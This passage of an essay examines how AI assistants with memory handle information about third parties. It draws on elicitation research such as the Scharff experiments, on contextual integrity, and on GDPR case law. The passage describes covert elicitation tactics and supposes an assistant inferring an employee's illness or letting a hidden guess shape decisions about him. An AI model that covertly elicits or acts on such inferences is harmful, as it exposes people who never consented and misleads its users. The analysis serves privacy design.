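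False statements are harder to spot as elicitation because the target feels helpful, or even defensive, while giving information away. The DCSA (2021) notes that a false statement is often a variation on criticism, and that many people will strongly defend work they care about. An elicitor can also cite someone else's research, which is particularly effective on a target who knows the field. The target's correction is likely to be accurate and may be fuller than the answer to a direct question.

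An elicitor can make a secret seem to be out already by pretending to know it. They might mention a shared acquaintance or a supposed news report, or ask a yes-or-no question that assumes the secret is true. Answering either yes or no to "Is Ben's treatment going well?" confirms that Ben is being treated.

Skilled elicitors also hide the question they care about. They may begin with a broad subject, narrow it to the real one and then broaden it again, or they may ask about a related subject instead. In the FBI's example, someone who asks about the catering for an office party may really want to know how outside suppliers get into the building.

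None of these lines is suspicious on its own, because friends say such things all the time. A better warning sign is a question that has little to do with the reason for the conversation. The FBI's suggested defences include giving a vague answer, changing the subject and asking "Why do you ask?" That question works well because an honest questioner usually has a reason ready.

### The Scharff experiments

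Psychologists have tested whether indirect methods obtain more information than plain questions. Most of their experiments copy the methods of Hanns Scharff, a German interrogator in the Second World War known for getting information from Allied prisoners through friendly conversation. Scharff noticed that prisoners tried to work out what he wanted so that they could withhold it, but saw no point in withholding what he already knew. He therefore recited what he knew at length, which suggested he knew everything. He made claims for prisoners to confirm or deny, didn't press them, and treated anything new they told him as unimportant.

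Pär Anders Granhag, Simon Oleszkiewicz and their colleagues turned this into a standard experiment. A volunteer, usually a student, reads about a fictional terrorist plot and plays an informant. The informant wants help from the police but has ties to the plotters, so tries to reveal neither too little nor too much. An interviewer who knows part of the story then uses either Scharff's tactics or the "direct approach", a mixture of open and specific questions. Afterwards the researchers count the new details and ask the informants how much they think they gave away.

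May (2017), in *Eliciting Information from Sources and Suspects*, reports a version of this experiment with 93 participants. Each informant had 24 pieces of information, of which the interviewer already knew 12. The researchers tried Scharff's tactics in two different orders:

| | Scharff, open question first | Scharff, claims first | Direct approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| New details revealed, on average | 4.0 | 4.5 | 1.8 |
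| New details informants thought they had revealed | 3.2 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Most common error | 69% underestimated | 67% underestimated | 87% overestimated |

Scharff's tactics produced more than twice as many new details as direct questions did, yet the informants interviewed with them thought they had revealed less than the others thought they had. They underestimated by about one detail each, which is a fairly small error. Informants who faced direct questions overestimated by more, perhaps because being questioned is memorable and they couldn't tell what the interviewer already knew.

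Several other experiments had similar results. In three described in Oleszkiewicz (2016), *Eliciting human intelligence*, with 60, 119 and 200 participants, Scharff's tactics obtained more new information than direct questions and left informants underestimating what they had revealed. In the second, the advantage depended on the interviewer's claims being correct, and a mixture of correct and incorrect claims did worse. In the third, the advantage was greatest with less cooperative informants. May, Granhag and Oleszkiewicz, in *Eliciting Intelligence Using the Scharff-Technique*, found the same overall results with 90 participants. Luke (2020), in *A meta‐analytic review of experimental tests of the interrogation technique*, combined the experiments available by then and concluded that the technique draws out more new information and makes people underestimate how much they have given.

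The results are mixed, though. In the first test, *Eliciting intelligence from sources* (Granhag, Montecinos and Oleszkiewicz, 2015), 93 participants revealed about the same amount whether they faced Scharff's tactics, open questions or specific questions. *Eliciting information from small cells of sources* (Granhag, Oleszkiewicz and Kleinman, 2016) also found no difference in the amount revealed by 180 people who learned about a plot in groups of three and then had separate interviews. Informants in the Scharff group still underestimated their own contributions and overestimated how much their companions had revealed. In *Gathering human intelligence via repeated interviewing* (Oleszkiewicz, Granhag and Kleinman), 66 students had three interviews each, which is closer to how people use an assistant. The tactics obtained more information overall, but the informants' underestimation was not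 statistically significant.

The effect on what people believe they have revealed therefore looks somewhat more consistent than the effect on how much they reveal. Most of the evidence comes from students with an invented secret and little to lose, and much of it comes from one group of researchers. The American government's High-Value Detainee Interrogation Group, which has an obvious use for such techniques, paid for two of the three experiments in Oleszkiewicz's thesis, although according to a press release on idw, a science news service, it had no part in designing them.

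Learning a countermeasure didn't help much either. In *Eliciting intelligence from sources informed about counter-interrogation strategies*, Rantamäki, Antfolk and colleagues advised half of their 120 informants to think about what the interviewer already knew and to offer only that. The advised informants gave an average of 1.62 details the interviewer already had, and the others gave 1.65. Awareness leaflets may help people notice elicitation, but noticing it may not be enough to resist it.

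A good elicitor needs few questions, which is a problem for the view that the questions are the harm. Oleszkiewicz, Granhag and Kleinman (2017), in *Eliciting information from human sources*, studied 64 Norwegian police officers who handle informants and trained half of them in Scharff's tactics. The trained officers asked an average of 1.3 questions per interview, against 8.0 for the rest, and obtained more new information. Norwegian military intelligence officers with similar training obtained about as much as their untrained colleagues, also with far fewer questions. A rule that only limited an assistant's questions would still let it elicit information with a remark such as "It must be hard to plan around Ben's treatment."

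### Do people really leave fragments unguarded?

The view also assumes that people disclose small, seemingly safe facts more readily than secrets. In *Managing disclosure outcomes in intelligence interviews*, Neequaye, Luke and Kollback (2024) argue that informants consider each piece of information separately, weighing the possible benefits of disclosing it against the possible harms, rather than being simply cooperative or uncooperative.

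People were more likely to disclose something when they expected to benefit from it, both in an initial study with 300 participants and in a larger replication. The researchers also proposed that people generally disclose less risky items more readily, but concluded that this "requires further examination". They expect informants to keep quiet about facts when they have little to gain or lose by sharing them, since disclosure brings no reward and might still cause trouble.

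Unlike an informant with divided loyalties, Ben's manager has a reason to share and hardly any reason not to, because each detail she provides gets her a better rota and any harm falls on Ben. Neequaye and colleagues call such details "unguarded information" and expect people to volunteer them with little or no prompting. That supports the worry about fragments, but it also suggests that an assistant would get many of them without any technique. The Scharff experiments measured what works on people who are holding something back, so they don't show that a friendly assistant would double what the manager reveals.

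### An assistant compared with a human elicitor

A human elicitor may have only one evening with the target and has to avoid seeming eager. An assistant is available at any hour, and a subject that yields nothing in March can come up again in April without anyone planning it. The manager made her three remarks over a period of weeks, and a person who wanted them would have had to stay in touch with her throughout.

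Elicitors and assistants are closer in warmth. Elicitors pretend to be good listeners, and an assistant can be polite and sympathetic in every reply. A manager who writes late at night about a difficult employee may welcome that sympathy. But she knows she is using software, so she may not feel obliged to confide in it in return. An assistant also can't honestly say that it has a deputy with the same problem, which rules out some of the most effective lines on the FBI's list.

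The assistant has a large advantage in recall, because a chat log keeps people's exact words, while an elicitor at a party has to remember what they said without taking notes. Memory also gives the assistant an honest version of Scharff's opening. If it begins, "Since Ben is away on Tuesday, Thursday and Saturday mornings," the manager may feel that the subject is already open and that one more detail adds little. But the same sentence reveals what the assistant has stored, and someone who hadn't expected it to remember Ben might become more careful.

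A chat also feels confidential, even if no one has promised that it is. No colleague is listening, and the assistant won't repeat the story in the staff room, so the manager might type things that she wouldn't say to another employee. But the chat is only partly confidential, because the company keeps the log.

The comparison matters most for follow-up questions. A human elicitor takes a risk with each one, because the target may wonder why a stranger is so interested in Ben. Users expect an assistant to ask for details, since details often improve the answer, so suspicion hardly limits it. But users can easily ignore a question from software. The manager can just type her next request, whereas a guest who walks away from a question at a party seems rude.

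### Accumulation without a collector

One objection is that an ordinary assistant isn't trying to find out about Ben. As the FBI and the DCSA describe it, elicitation requires someone who wants particular facts and conceals that aim. If the assistant asks how long Ben is away because the rota has a gap, the manager can see that the question is meant to help fill it. An operator can give a chatbot a hidden aim, as researchers have done in experiments, but that would be a different product from the one the manager thinks she is using.

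This objection succeeds against the word "elicitation" but is less successful against the worry, because a record can grow without anybody wanting it to. The assistant asks the manager a question to help with the rota, and the application stores the answer. Three weeks later, the same thing happens with a question asked for the trade fair. Each question had an innocent purpose, but both answers are now in the same record, and anyone curious about Ben who later gets into it can learn from them without having asked the questions. A human elicitor's purpose matters partly because it makes the questions add up to something, and an assistant's storage can have the same result.

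But if purpose doesn't matter, it is unclear why questions should matter more than volunteered remarks, which the application stores in the same way. Even if the assistant had never asked a question, the manager's three remarks would have been enough to suggest dialysis. Questions can therefore explain only the additional harm from the information that is in the record because the assistant asked for it.

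That additional harm may still be worth preventing, because it is the part the assistant's designers control most directly. They can't stop a manager from mentioning Ben, and storing less about him makes the assistant less useful to her, but she loses almost nothing if the assistant doesn't ask unnecessary questions.

### Questions the rota needs

A practical test for a question is whether any likely answer would change the work. When the manager asks for the rota, the assistant could reasonably ask whether Ben can start at one o'clock on the days he is away in the morning, because the answer determines whether he or somebody else gets the afternoon shift. "What does he do on those mornings?" fails the test, since the rota is the same whether he is at a clinic or looking after a child. "Is Ben all right?" also fails, however kindly meant, and is more revealing because the manager might answer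 with anything about his health that has been worrying her.

For some requests, the assistant does need to know the reason. If the manager wanted advice on how to support an employee who is often exhausted, the assistant might have to ask whether the employee has told her about a health problem. The test depends on the task, so a list of forbidden subjects can't replace it.

A necessary question can also bring out more than the task needs. While planning the summer rota, the assistant might ask how long the arrangement will last and learn that Ben is waiting for a transplant. It only needed to ask, "Should I keep the same mornings free until September?" This yes-or-no question contains a presumption, much like the leading questions on the FBI's list, but only about dates.

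The staff lunch is the hardest case. The caterer has to know whether Ben is allergic to bananas and tomatoes or just avoids them, because an allergy affects how the whole kitchen works. The assistant can reasonably ask, "Is it an allergy?", but the manager might answer, "No, I think it's something to do with his kidneys." The assistant could instead ask whether the caterer must keep those foods out of the kitchen or only off Ben's plate. The caterer would get the same instruction, and the manager would have less reason to explain why Ben avoids them.

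## Contextual integrity and the view that the flow is the harm

Ben told his manager which mornings he couldn't work because she needed to know. He is unlikely to mind if she tells the colleague who covers for him, but he probably will mind if she gives the same information to a firm that is thinking of hiring him. People who see the flow as the harm start from this difference. They accept that information about people has to flow, and they ask whether it flows in the way that people in that setting expect.

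The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum (2004) developed contextual integrity in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* to explain why surveillance troubles people even when it records only what happens in public. She argued that every setting has norms about information. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, divides these into norms of appropriateness, which cover what is fitting to reveal in a setting, and norms of flow, which cover how information may travel. Breaking either kind violates privacy. In her later book, *Privacy in Context*, Nissenbaum argued that people object to improper sharing, not to sharing itself. In an example from *6.6.3 Privacy*, a section of the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, many patients wouldn't mind if their doctor sent their records to another doctor, but would be unhappy if the doctor sold them to a marketing company.

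Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, stated the view most strongly: "There is nothing wrong with sharing or gathering information about ourselves and others." She doesn't count every collection as a violation because she rejects the idea that privacy means secrecy or minimisation. Under that definition, people would have to give up some privacy for every rota, prescription and bank loan. She defines privacy as appropriate flow, so a manager can plan her shifts without reducing Ben's privacy.

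### The five parameters

Nissenbaum describes an information flow by five parameters. The subject is the person the information is about, the sender passes it on, and the recipient gets it. She identifies all three by their roles, because a doctor and a landlord can receive the same fact under different norms. The information type is the kind of fact, such as a salary or a symptom. The transmission principle is the condition under which the information moves. Consent is the most familiar condition, but information can also move in confidence, in return for similar information, for money, or because a law requires it.

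Anyone who leaves out a parameter may miss a change in the flow. For example, people can see a passer-by looking at them but can't see who is watching through a street camera, so the flow is no longer reciprocal. Defenders of the camera sometimes overlook this change when they argue that any passer-by could see the people it films.

Suppose in September Ben applies to another garden centre and asks his manager for a reference. She asks the assistant to draft it. The software retrieves the saved note about his mornings, and in the draft the assistant praises Ben for arranging his regular absences well in advance.

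| Parameter | Ben tells his manager | She asks for a rota | She sends the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Ben | His manager | His manager, using the assistant's draft |
| Recipient | His manager | The assistant and the company that runs it | The employer Ben hopes to join |
| Subject | Ben | Ben | Ben |
| Information type | Hours he can work | Hours he can work | A history of regular absence |
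| Transmission principle | So that she can plan shifts | To get a rota, under the company's terms | As an assessment of his work, at his request |

The conversation between Ben and his manager follows ordinary workplace norms. The request for a rota is harder to judge. It resembles entering people's hours into scheduling software, which managers do all the time, except that the company may keep the remark and use it for purposes unrelated to shifts.

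The reference is the clearest departure. Its recipient is deciding whether to hire Ben, so a fact about his shifts becomes evidence of his reliability. Ben asked his manager for the letter, but he didn't ask her to include his timetable. The assistant's draft is not a breach until she sends it, because she already knew his hours. She might not notice the line, since it reads as a compliment, and if an agent sent letters by itself, she would have no chance to catch it.

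Nissenbaum treats a departure from the norms as a prima facie breach, meaning it counts as wrong unless someone can justify it. To judge a justification, she would weigh the interests of everyone affected, then ethical and political values such as fairness, and then the purposes of the setting. Doctors keep patients' secrets partly to protect the patients and partly because frightened patients might lie or stay away, which would defeat the purpose of medicine. The same reasoning can count against the person the information is about, as when a doctor reports an infectious disease to public health officials.

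The new employer has an interest in knowing when Ben can work, but it can ask him. If references routinely included such details, employees would have a reason to tell their managers less, which would make the rotas worse too.

### When each flow is proper and the result is not

Nissenbaum has long opposed the argument that nobody can object when a company gathers facts that others could already see. A company that records ten of someone's shopping trips is not the same as ten people who each see the person's trolley on a different day, because the recipient is different. She asks what new fact the combination reveals, who now has it, and which norms apply to facts of that kind, rather than concluding that combining facts is wrong in itself.

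The American retailer Target, for example, analysed purchases to identify customers who were pregnant. Companies defend such practices by saying that they obtained the purchase records legitimately and may infer what they like from them. Nissenbaum objects that this applies the loose norms for information about vitamin and toiletry purchases to information about pregnancy. The commonsense approach, she writes, would be to apply the strict norms for pregnancy to the vitamin purchases instead. She accepts neither approach as a general rule, because the flow of information about a pregnancy needs its own assessment. The quality of the statistics behind the inference doesn't affect whether that flow is appropriate.

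She compares this to a fertiliser bomb, which nobody would defend by saying its ingredients are harmless. Concern about the bomb can still justify some control over the ingredients. In 2011 the US government proposed requiring anyone who bought more than a set amount of ammonium nitrate to register, but it didn't propose banning sales. An assistant could treat Ben's details similarly, using the note about bananas for meals but not for travel requests. This remedy is milder than the one the collection view suggests, because the manager would still get her lunch order.

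Suppose, though, that the manager asks about the three-day staff outing and the assistant recommends a hotel near a dialysis clinic, for Ben's sake. The advice is based on three remarks she made, and she may have shared each of them appropriately. But a manager normally learns of an employee's diagnosis only if the employee decides to reveal it. On Nissenbaum's account, the advice is therefore a prima facie breach, even though the assistant told the manager only what her own remarks implied.

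### Facts that nobody ever transmitted

The example is also difficult for the theory because Nissenbaum defines a flow as the passage of information from one party to another, and nobody told the assistant that Ben was ill. If the assistant tells the manager, the assistant can at least count as the sender. But if the application only stored a guess the model made while drafting the rota, the company would hold a claim about Ben's health that nobody had sent.

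Nissenbaum answers that a company can't avoid a norm by learning something another way. If the norms let Facebook know a user's sexual orientation only when the user posts it, then working it out from the user's friends is also a prima facie breach. This result is sensible, but it stretches the theory, because a breach no longer requires information to move between people. It requires only that somebody comes to hold the information improperly, which is close to what critics of the collection believe.

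The theory is harder to apply to a guess that influences an answer without appearing in it. If the manager asks whom to consider for promotion, the assistant might leave Ben off the list because he seems ill. She learns nothing about his kidneys, so no health information has flowed to her, yet Ben has lost a chance at the job. Anupam Datta, a computer scientist who has worked with Nissenbaum, has urged her to add use as a sixth parameter, which would cover this case. Nissenbaum wrote in 2019 that she was increasingly persuaded, mainly because a company can obtain data by buying the company that holds it. She and her colleagues were also working on a way to account for where information came from, for cases where its type no longer gives enough protection.

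She considers some data even harder to judge. Most people have no norms about a mouse click because it means nothing to them until they learn that it was a search for syphilis. Ben's remarks are easier to judge because they are ordinary sentences. But an application may also store each one as an embedding, which is a list of numbers that few people could have expectations about.

### What people expect of an assistant's memory

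Applying a theory based on norms requires evidence of what the norms are. In *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) held roughly hour-long interviews with 12 disabled adults in the United States about what they tell assistants about their disabilities. They analysed the interviews using the five parameters of contextual integrity.

Participants judged the same disclosure differently depending on whom they saw as the recipient. Six thought mainly of the assistant, which they saw as helpful and unlikely to judge them, and found disclosure easier than with people. Three thought mainly of the company behind it and disclosed less than they would to someone they trusted. The researchers concluded that memory changes the transmission principle, because something a user said once for one task becomes available for every later task.

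Seven participants welcomed this because it saved them from explaining themselves repeatedly. But the assistant also used stored details where they didn't belong. One participant had mentioned that caregivers help in the mornings, and the assistant ended every suggestion to drink water with a reminder to have a caregiver loosen the bottle cap. Another did research for clients, and the assistant began to treat a client's details as the participant's own.

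Two participants said a remembered detail should be relevant to the current task, and one of them also wanted the assistant to explain why it was bringing the detail up. Eight participants discussed a control for choosing whether the assistant remembers each message, and four of them didn't want one. One of those four said nobody could specify in advance when a fact would be relevant, which supports Nissenbaum's emphasis on the setting where information ends up. Benchmarks such as CIMemories now test models on a similar idea.

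Relevance would do little to help Ben, however, because all three remarks about him are relevant to the staff outing. An explanation might help more if it prompted his manager to take the line about absences out of the reference.

In a larger study, *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) showed 300 American ChatGPT users 30 short scenarios each, which produced 9,000 judgements. In every scenario, somebody had shared the participant's ChatGPT conversations with an outside body. The researchers randomly varied seven details, including the recipient, the purpose, the kind of conversation and whether the user had consented. Participants rated how appropriate and how concerning the sharing was, from 0 to 100.

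They disliked most of it, with averages of 37.6 for appropriateness and 67.3 for concern. Not telling users at all lowered appropriateness by about 4 points compared with asking for consent, while telling them without asking was rated about the same as asking. Leaving in identifying details lowered appropriateness by 2 points, and failing to anonymise the conversations lowered it by a little over 1. The recipient, its location, the purpose and the kind of conversation had no detectable effect.

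This fits poorly with contextual integrity, which implies that people should react differently when the recipient is a hospital than when it is an insurance company. Nissenbaum cites two earlier scenario studies, which she ran with Kirsten Martin, in which people took account of all five parameters. Tran and colleagues think their cautious analysis is more likely to have missed real effects than to have found false ones. They also suggest that their participants may have objected to any sharing of chats, whoever received them. The result may therefore reflect views about chat logs leaving the company more than norms in general.

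The scenarios didn't cover memory. The closest question was whether participants would let a chatbot use their chat history to give more personalised answers. The average response was 62.9, on the willing side of neutral, compared with 16.6 for email.

Neither study asked about mentioned persons. Some scenarios involved conversations about the user's "social life and personal relationships", which must include other people, but every question was about "my ChatGPT data" and the only consent considered was the user's. In the interviews, other people came up only in passing. The participant whose assistant mixed up the client's details corrected the error, but nobody asked the client whether the assistant should have had those details. The studies therefore provide some evidence about what Ben's manager might expect of her assistant, but none about what Ben might expect of it.

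### Are the norms too new?

One objection is that assistants with memory have existed for only a few years, so there may be no settled norms to break. Many users may not understand memory well enough to form norms about it. Most assume that what they disclose stays within a single chat, according to *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), an audit of ChatGPT logs and memory, and one of Taheri and colleagues' interviewees learned during the interview that assistants have memory at all. Nissenbaum concedes that it may sometimes be impossible to find established norms to compare a new flow with.

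Mussgnug (2024), in *Technology as uncharted territory*, argues that a familiar setting doesn't become new when people use a new tool in it. Companies that offer mental health chatbots as a substitute for therapy enter a field with long-established confidentiality rules, which still apply when people confide in software. Mussgnug recommends a moderate conservatism because existing norms often contain lessons from past failures. Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, similarly argued that rules suited to each setting should limit what websites collect and share, because users can't understand enough for their consent to protect them.

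The reply works well for Ben's reference. People wrote references long before AI assistants existed, and a human secretary who knew Ben's hours from typing the rota would probably have known to leave them out. The reply helps less with the months in between, when the note sits in memory, because the assistant could be compared to a secretary, a personnel file, a private notebook or a friend the manager confides in, and people have different expectations of each.

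In such cases, Nissenbaum skips the comparison with older norms and falls back on assessing interests, values and purposes directly. That makes a judgement possible, but people who disagree about how to weigh Ben's interests against his manager's will still reach different answers. Old norms can also be unfair. If employers in Ben's trade had always passed on details of staff absences, anyone applying the theory would start by presuming that the reference was fine, and Ben would have to show why it wasn't. Nissenbaum acknowledges that a norm may survive because it suits powerful people, and hopes that careful analysis will expose this.

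## The view that users may speak freely about others

Nobody can describe their own life without describing other people. A woman who wants to leave a violent partner has to explain what he has done, whether he owns a gun and when he is out of the house. A man caring for his mother may need advice about her confusion, her money and her incontinence. The woman might put herself in danger by asking her partner's permission to discuss him, and the mother may no longer be able to give hers. People who see little harm in an assistant keeping a record of such details start from cases like these. They point out that people have always taken such problems to friends, doctors and helplines, and that most advice would be useless if users had to leave out the person it concerns.

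Memory strengthens the case for letting users speak freely about others, because combining remarks can help people as well as expose them. Suppose a daughter mentions in March that her father takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, and asks in May which painkiller to buy for his sore knee. An assistant that remembers the first remark can warn her about ibuprofen, which makes dangerous bleeding more likely in people on warfarin. Neither remark revealed the danger by itself, and combining them benefits the father, who is the person being discussed. Similarly, a woman may describe arguments about money, friends and phone calls over several months, and an assistant that remembers them all may suggest that her partner is controlling her.

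Companies advertise memory as a way for users to avoid repeating themselves. This also matters more than usual to someone in an abusive relationship, who may want to describe it only once.

Defenders add that a private note doesn't affect Ben until somebody misuses it, and that the law can punish the misuse. If his manager refuses to promote him because she thinks he is ill, she may break discrimination law whether she got the idea from an assistant or from watching him at lunch. But this protects Ben only if he finds out about the misuse, and if a hidden guess by the assistant influenced the decision, even his manager may not know.

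### Volokh's free-speech argument

The American law professor Eugene Volokh gave the view its best-known legal form. *Freedom of Speech and Information Privacy* (Volokh, 2000) argues that a right to control information about oneself, though it sounds appealing, is really "a right to have the government stop you from speaking about me". The First Amendment to the US Constitution generally prevents the government from doing that, whether the speaker is a reporter, a business or a neighbour.

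Volokh admitted that privacy restrictions don't much upset him and that he might even like to stop others from talking about him. He worried about the precedent they would set. If judges let the government restrict speech about Ben's diet because it is of no public concern, officials could use the same reasoning against sexually themed speech. Universities could likewise defend speech codes if judges accept that a privacy restriction protects people's dignity or civil rights. His case against privacy rules therefore depends on his prediction that judges would extend the reasoning behind them to other speech.

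Volokh made a large exception for promises. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the Supreme Court held that a court can enforce a promise not to reveal something without violating the First Amendment. Volokh extended this to implied promises, such as those that doctors and lawyers make when they agree to advise someone, but he doubted that customers expect any such promise from a grocer.

The exception matters for assistants because some users owe the mentioned person confidentiality. A therapist who types a patient's story into a chatbot may be breaking a promise, and Volokh's argument wouldn't protect her. A sister worried about her brother has usually promised nothing. Ben's manager is somewhere in between. She would have a duty of discretion about his illness if he had told her about it in confidence, but hardly one about the hours he can work. Volokh tentatively accepted that a legislature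 could write a promise of confidentiality into certain transactions, as long as the parties could openly disclaim it. Such a law might cover what employees tell managers about their health.

Edwin Baker, another American legal scholar, went further in *Autonomy and informational privacy, or gossip*, arguing that free speech should prevail even over the right to sue someone for spreading private information. In a later video, *The First Amendment and Privacy*, Volokh describes the existing law more cautiously and says that it can "pretty rarely" stop people, on privacy grounds, from saying things about others.

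### What the argument doesn't settle

Volokh confined his argument to restrictions on communication. He set aside rules against eavesdropping, for example, and rules that make credit bureaus tell people about reports on them. He also thought it unclear how far the First Amendment protects gathering information by means other than speech. A law could make an assistant's provider delete old chats, or tell Ben what it held about him, without limiting what his manager could say. Such a law would therefore need a separate analysis.

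The argument also protects more speech than the woman with the violent partner needs. Volokh counts businesses as speakers, so it would cover a provider that told an insurer about Ben. The manager's contract with the provider might forbid this, but Ben has no contract with the provider. In *Personalization and Privacy*, Volokh observes that companies that record what customers tell them can easily pass it on, usually for money. The Supreme Court gave such companies some support in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), a case about doctors who, like Ben, were described in someone else's records. It struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale and use of pharmacy records showing what individual doctors prescribed.

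Inferences are a harder case. A post on the blog Technology Liberation Front uses the example of a local butcher to argue that businesses have always drawn inferences about people, and warns that a law against some inferences could conflict with the First Amendment. It also expresses doubt that anyone could define which inferences to forbid. Both points have some force against a rule that stops an assistant from telling a user what it has inferred, but less against a rule about storing a guess nobody asked for, because the user loses no chance to speak and may not know the guess exists.

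The free speech argument is therefore strongest for what the user types, and the usefulness argument also supports remembering those words for that user's later requests. Neither argument does much to justify the provider using Ben's details for advertising or selling them.

### The household exemption in Europe

European law starts from the opposite presumption. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), anyone who stores or uses information about an identifiable person needs a legal basis for it. It exempts individuals engaged in a "purely personal or household activity", which gives them a similar freedom to talk about others. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has said that this exemption covers letters and address books even when they incidentally concern other people's private lives.

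The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) set an early limit on the exemption for personal or household activities in *Lindqvist* (2003). Bodil Lindqvist, who taught religious classes for a Swedish parish, had published web pages about herself and her colleagues. One page mentioned that a colleague had injured her foot and was working half-time on medical grounds. The court held that this was information about health. It also held that the exemption did not apply, because Lindqvist had made the information available to an indefinite number of people.

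The statement about letters comes from the CJEU's *František Ryneš v Úřad pro ochranu osobních údajů* (2014). After strangers had repeatedly attacked his family and home, Ryneš installed a camera that filmed his entrance, the public footpath and the door of the house opposite. Its footage helped to identify two people suspected of breaking a window, and one of them complained that Ryneš had filmed him without consent. The CJEU held that the exemption must be read narrowly and did not cover a camera pointed at a public space. It added that courts could still consider his interest in protecting his family when deciding whether the filming was lawful.

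*Ryneš* made the boundary depend partly on place, and *The Expanding Scope of the Data Protection Directive* (2016) criticises this "spatial logic" as both too broad and too narrow. It is certainly awkward to apply to a chat, which a user may type at home and a company may store in another country. A chat is probably most like a letter, since the daughter who asks about her father's painkillers is writing to one recipient, not publishing. She has a good claim to the exemption, but Ben's manager doesn't, because planning shifts is work rather than a household activity.

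The provider can't use the exemption. It covers only a "natural person", meaning a human being, not a company, and the GDPR's preamble states that the regulation still applies to businesses that supply the means for household activities. The daughter may therefore be free to type a sentence, but the provider has legal duties as soon as it stores that sentence. Those duties fall mainly on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to use the data. The controller is normally the provider for a personal account, but usually the customer for a business account, where the provider acts on the customer's instructions.

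### Telling people that they are in the record

Article 14 of the GDPR applies when a controller gets someone's data from somebody else. The controller has to tell the person who it is, what data it has and why, and where the data came from, generally within a month. Read literally, the article would require an AI provider to write to an employee whose manager mentioned them when asking the assistant for a rota.

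The notice could itself cause harm. The provider probably has no address for Ben and would have to collect more information about him to find one. The notice would also tell him that his manager discusses him with an AI assistant. A similar notice sent to a user's violent partner could get somebody hurt.

Article 14 has exceptions that fit these problems. The controller need not inform the person if doing so is impossible, would take disproportionate effort or would seriously impair the purpose of the processing, or if professional secrecy applies. The exception for disproportionate effort is older than the GDPR, and the CJEU's *Judgment in Case C-212/13* (2014), the press release on *Ryneš*, mentions it as one way the earlier law accommodated people like Ryneš. A controller that relies on this exception must protect people in other ways, such as by publishing the information it would otherwise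 have given them. Google's general privacy notice for Gemini does something like this, but it only helps people who think to read it.

People who are mentioned also have a right to see their data, correct errors, object to the processing and, in some circumstances, have the data erased. Correction matters because a stored guess may be wrong. Jansen's *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* describes a complaint that the campaign group noyb filed in 2025 after ChatGPT falsely stated that a Norwegian man had murdered two of his children. Ireland's regulator is now handling the complaint. Jansen argues that whether a false output counts as personal data depends on whether it appears factual or fictional. By that test, a note that "Ben is probably on dialysis" would be personal data even if it were false.

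### When ordinary remarks count as sensitive

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits using information about matters such as health, religion and sexual orientation unless an exception applies. The best-known exception is the explicit consent of the person it concerns. None of the three remarks about Ben mentions his health, so it matters whether the law also covers what can be inferred from them.

The CJEU chose the second approach in its 2022 ruling in case C-184/20. A Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published most of each declaration online, including the names of partners. The CJEU observed that a partner's name could reveal someone's sexual orientation. According to the law firm Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"*, the court held that data "liable indirectly to reveal" sensitive information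 must have the same protection as data that reveal it directly.

Bird & Bird's *What is in a name?* explains why the ruling is about combinations of information. A name such as Max or Alex doesn't concern anyone's sexual orientation by itself, but can reveal it when paired with a spouse's name. The case also involved people who, like Ben, had declared nothing themselves. The CJEU thought the commission could have met its aims by writing "spouse" or "partner" instead of the name, which would have removed the linking cue. An assistant could similarly omit the name and save "one colleague is away on Tuesday mornings", although that would be less useful for planning the next rota.

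Two differences make the ruling harder to apply to Ben. The commission published the names on a public website, while his manager's chats are private. And the sex of someone's spouse reveals far more about their orientation than a dislike of bananas reveals about their kidneys. The second difference matters less after *Lindenapotheke* (2024), in which the CJEU treated orders for medicines from an online pharmacy as health data even though the customers were only probably buying for themselves. The court also recognised that an order could reveal the health of someone else the customer had mentioned, such as a relative.

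The court gave no figure for how probable the inference must be. In the invented calculation, one remark gave a 1 in 100 chance, and a rule that covered inferences that weak would make most remarks about food sensitive. If the rule covered only near-certain inferences, it would not cover the one about Ben, even with all three remarks. With a threshold between these two, a further remark could turn the earlier ones into sensitive data without anyone editing them.

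A German court has since applied Article 9 strictly to a chatbot. In Landgericht Köln's *33 O 120/24* (2026), a federation of consumer organisations sued a company in the Snap group over My AI, a chatbot built on ChatGPT in Snapchat. Snap had notified users that, unlike in chats with friends, it kept everything in My AI chats until they deleted it, and that it could use what they typed to personalise advertisements. Snap argued that it never wanted sensitive information, so any that users typed was "imposed" on it.

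The judges rejected this. *LG Köln zu KI-Chatbot* (2026), a post on the German data-protection blog de lege data, explains that they found no basis in the wording of Article 9 or in CJEU rulings for making the article's application depend on what the company intends. They noted that My AI had invited users to ask it all sorts of questions, and that most users would never see Snap's advice to leave out sensitive details. The court ordered Snap to stop using the chats for advertising without a legal basis, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. According to Hesse's *Landgericht Köln* (2026), the ruling was not yet final in mid-October.

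The case concerned users' own data, but its reasoning depends on what a text contains, not whom it describes. The result could be stricter for a mentioned person, because a user can consent to storing her own health data but not her father's. The other exceptions, which include medical care, legal claims and information the person has made public, would rarely cover a daughter's question about painkillers. Read literally, Article 9 could forbid the provider from storing the remark about warfarin that later protects her father.

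The CJEU has avoided a similar result for search engines, which can't ask for consent from everyone who appears on a web page. In *GC and Others v CNIL* (2019), it held that Article 9 applies to a search engine within the limits of its responsibilities and powers, and takes effect when somebody asks for a link to be removed. A court could treat an assistant's memory the same way. That would preserve the daughter's warning, but it would put the burden of asking for removal on people who don't know they are in the record.

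### Marketplaces, agents and training data

In August 2018, somebody posted an advertisement on a Romanian online marketplace saying that a woman was offering sexual services, and included her photographs and phone number without her permission, according to SCL's *ECJ rules online marketplaces are responsible for personal data in user ads* (2025). Her case against the site's owner, Russmedia, reached the CJEU and led to the most demanding recent ruling on data about other people.

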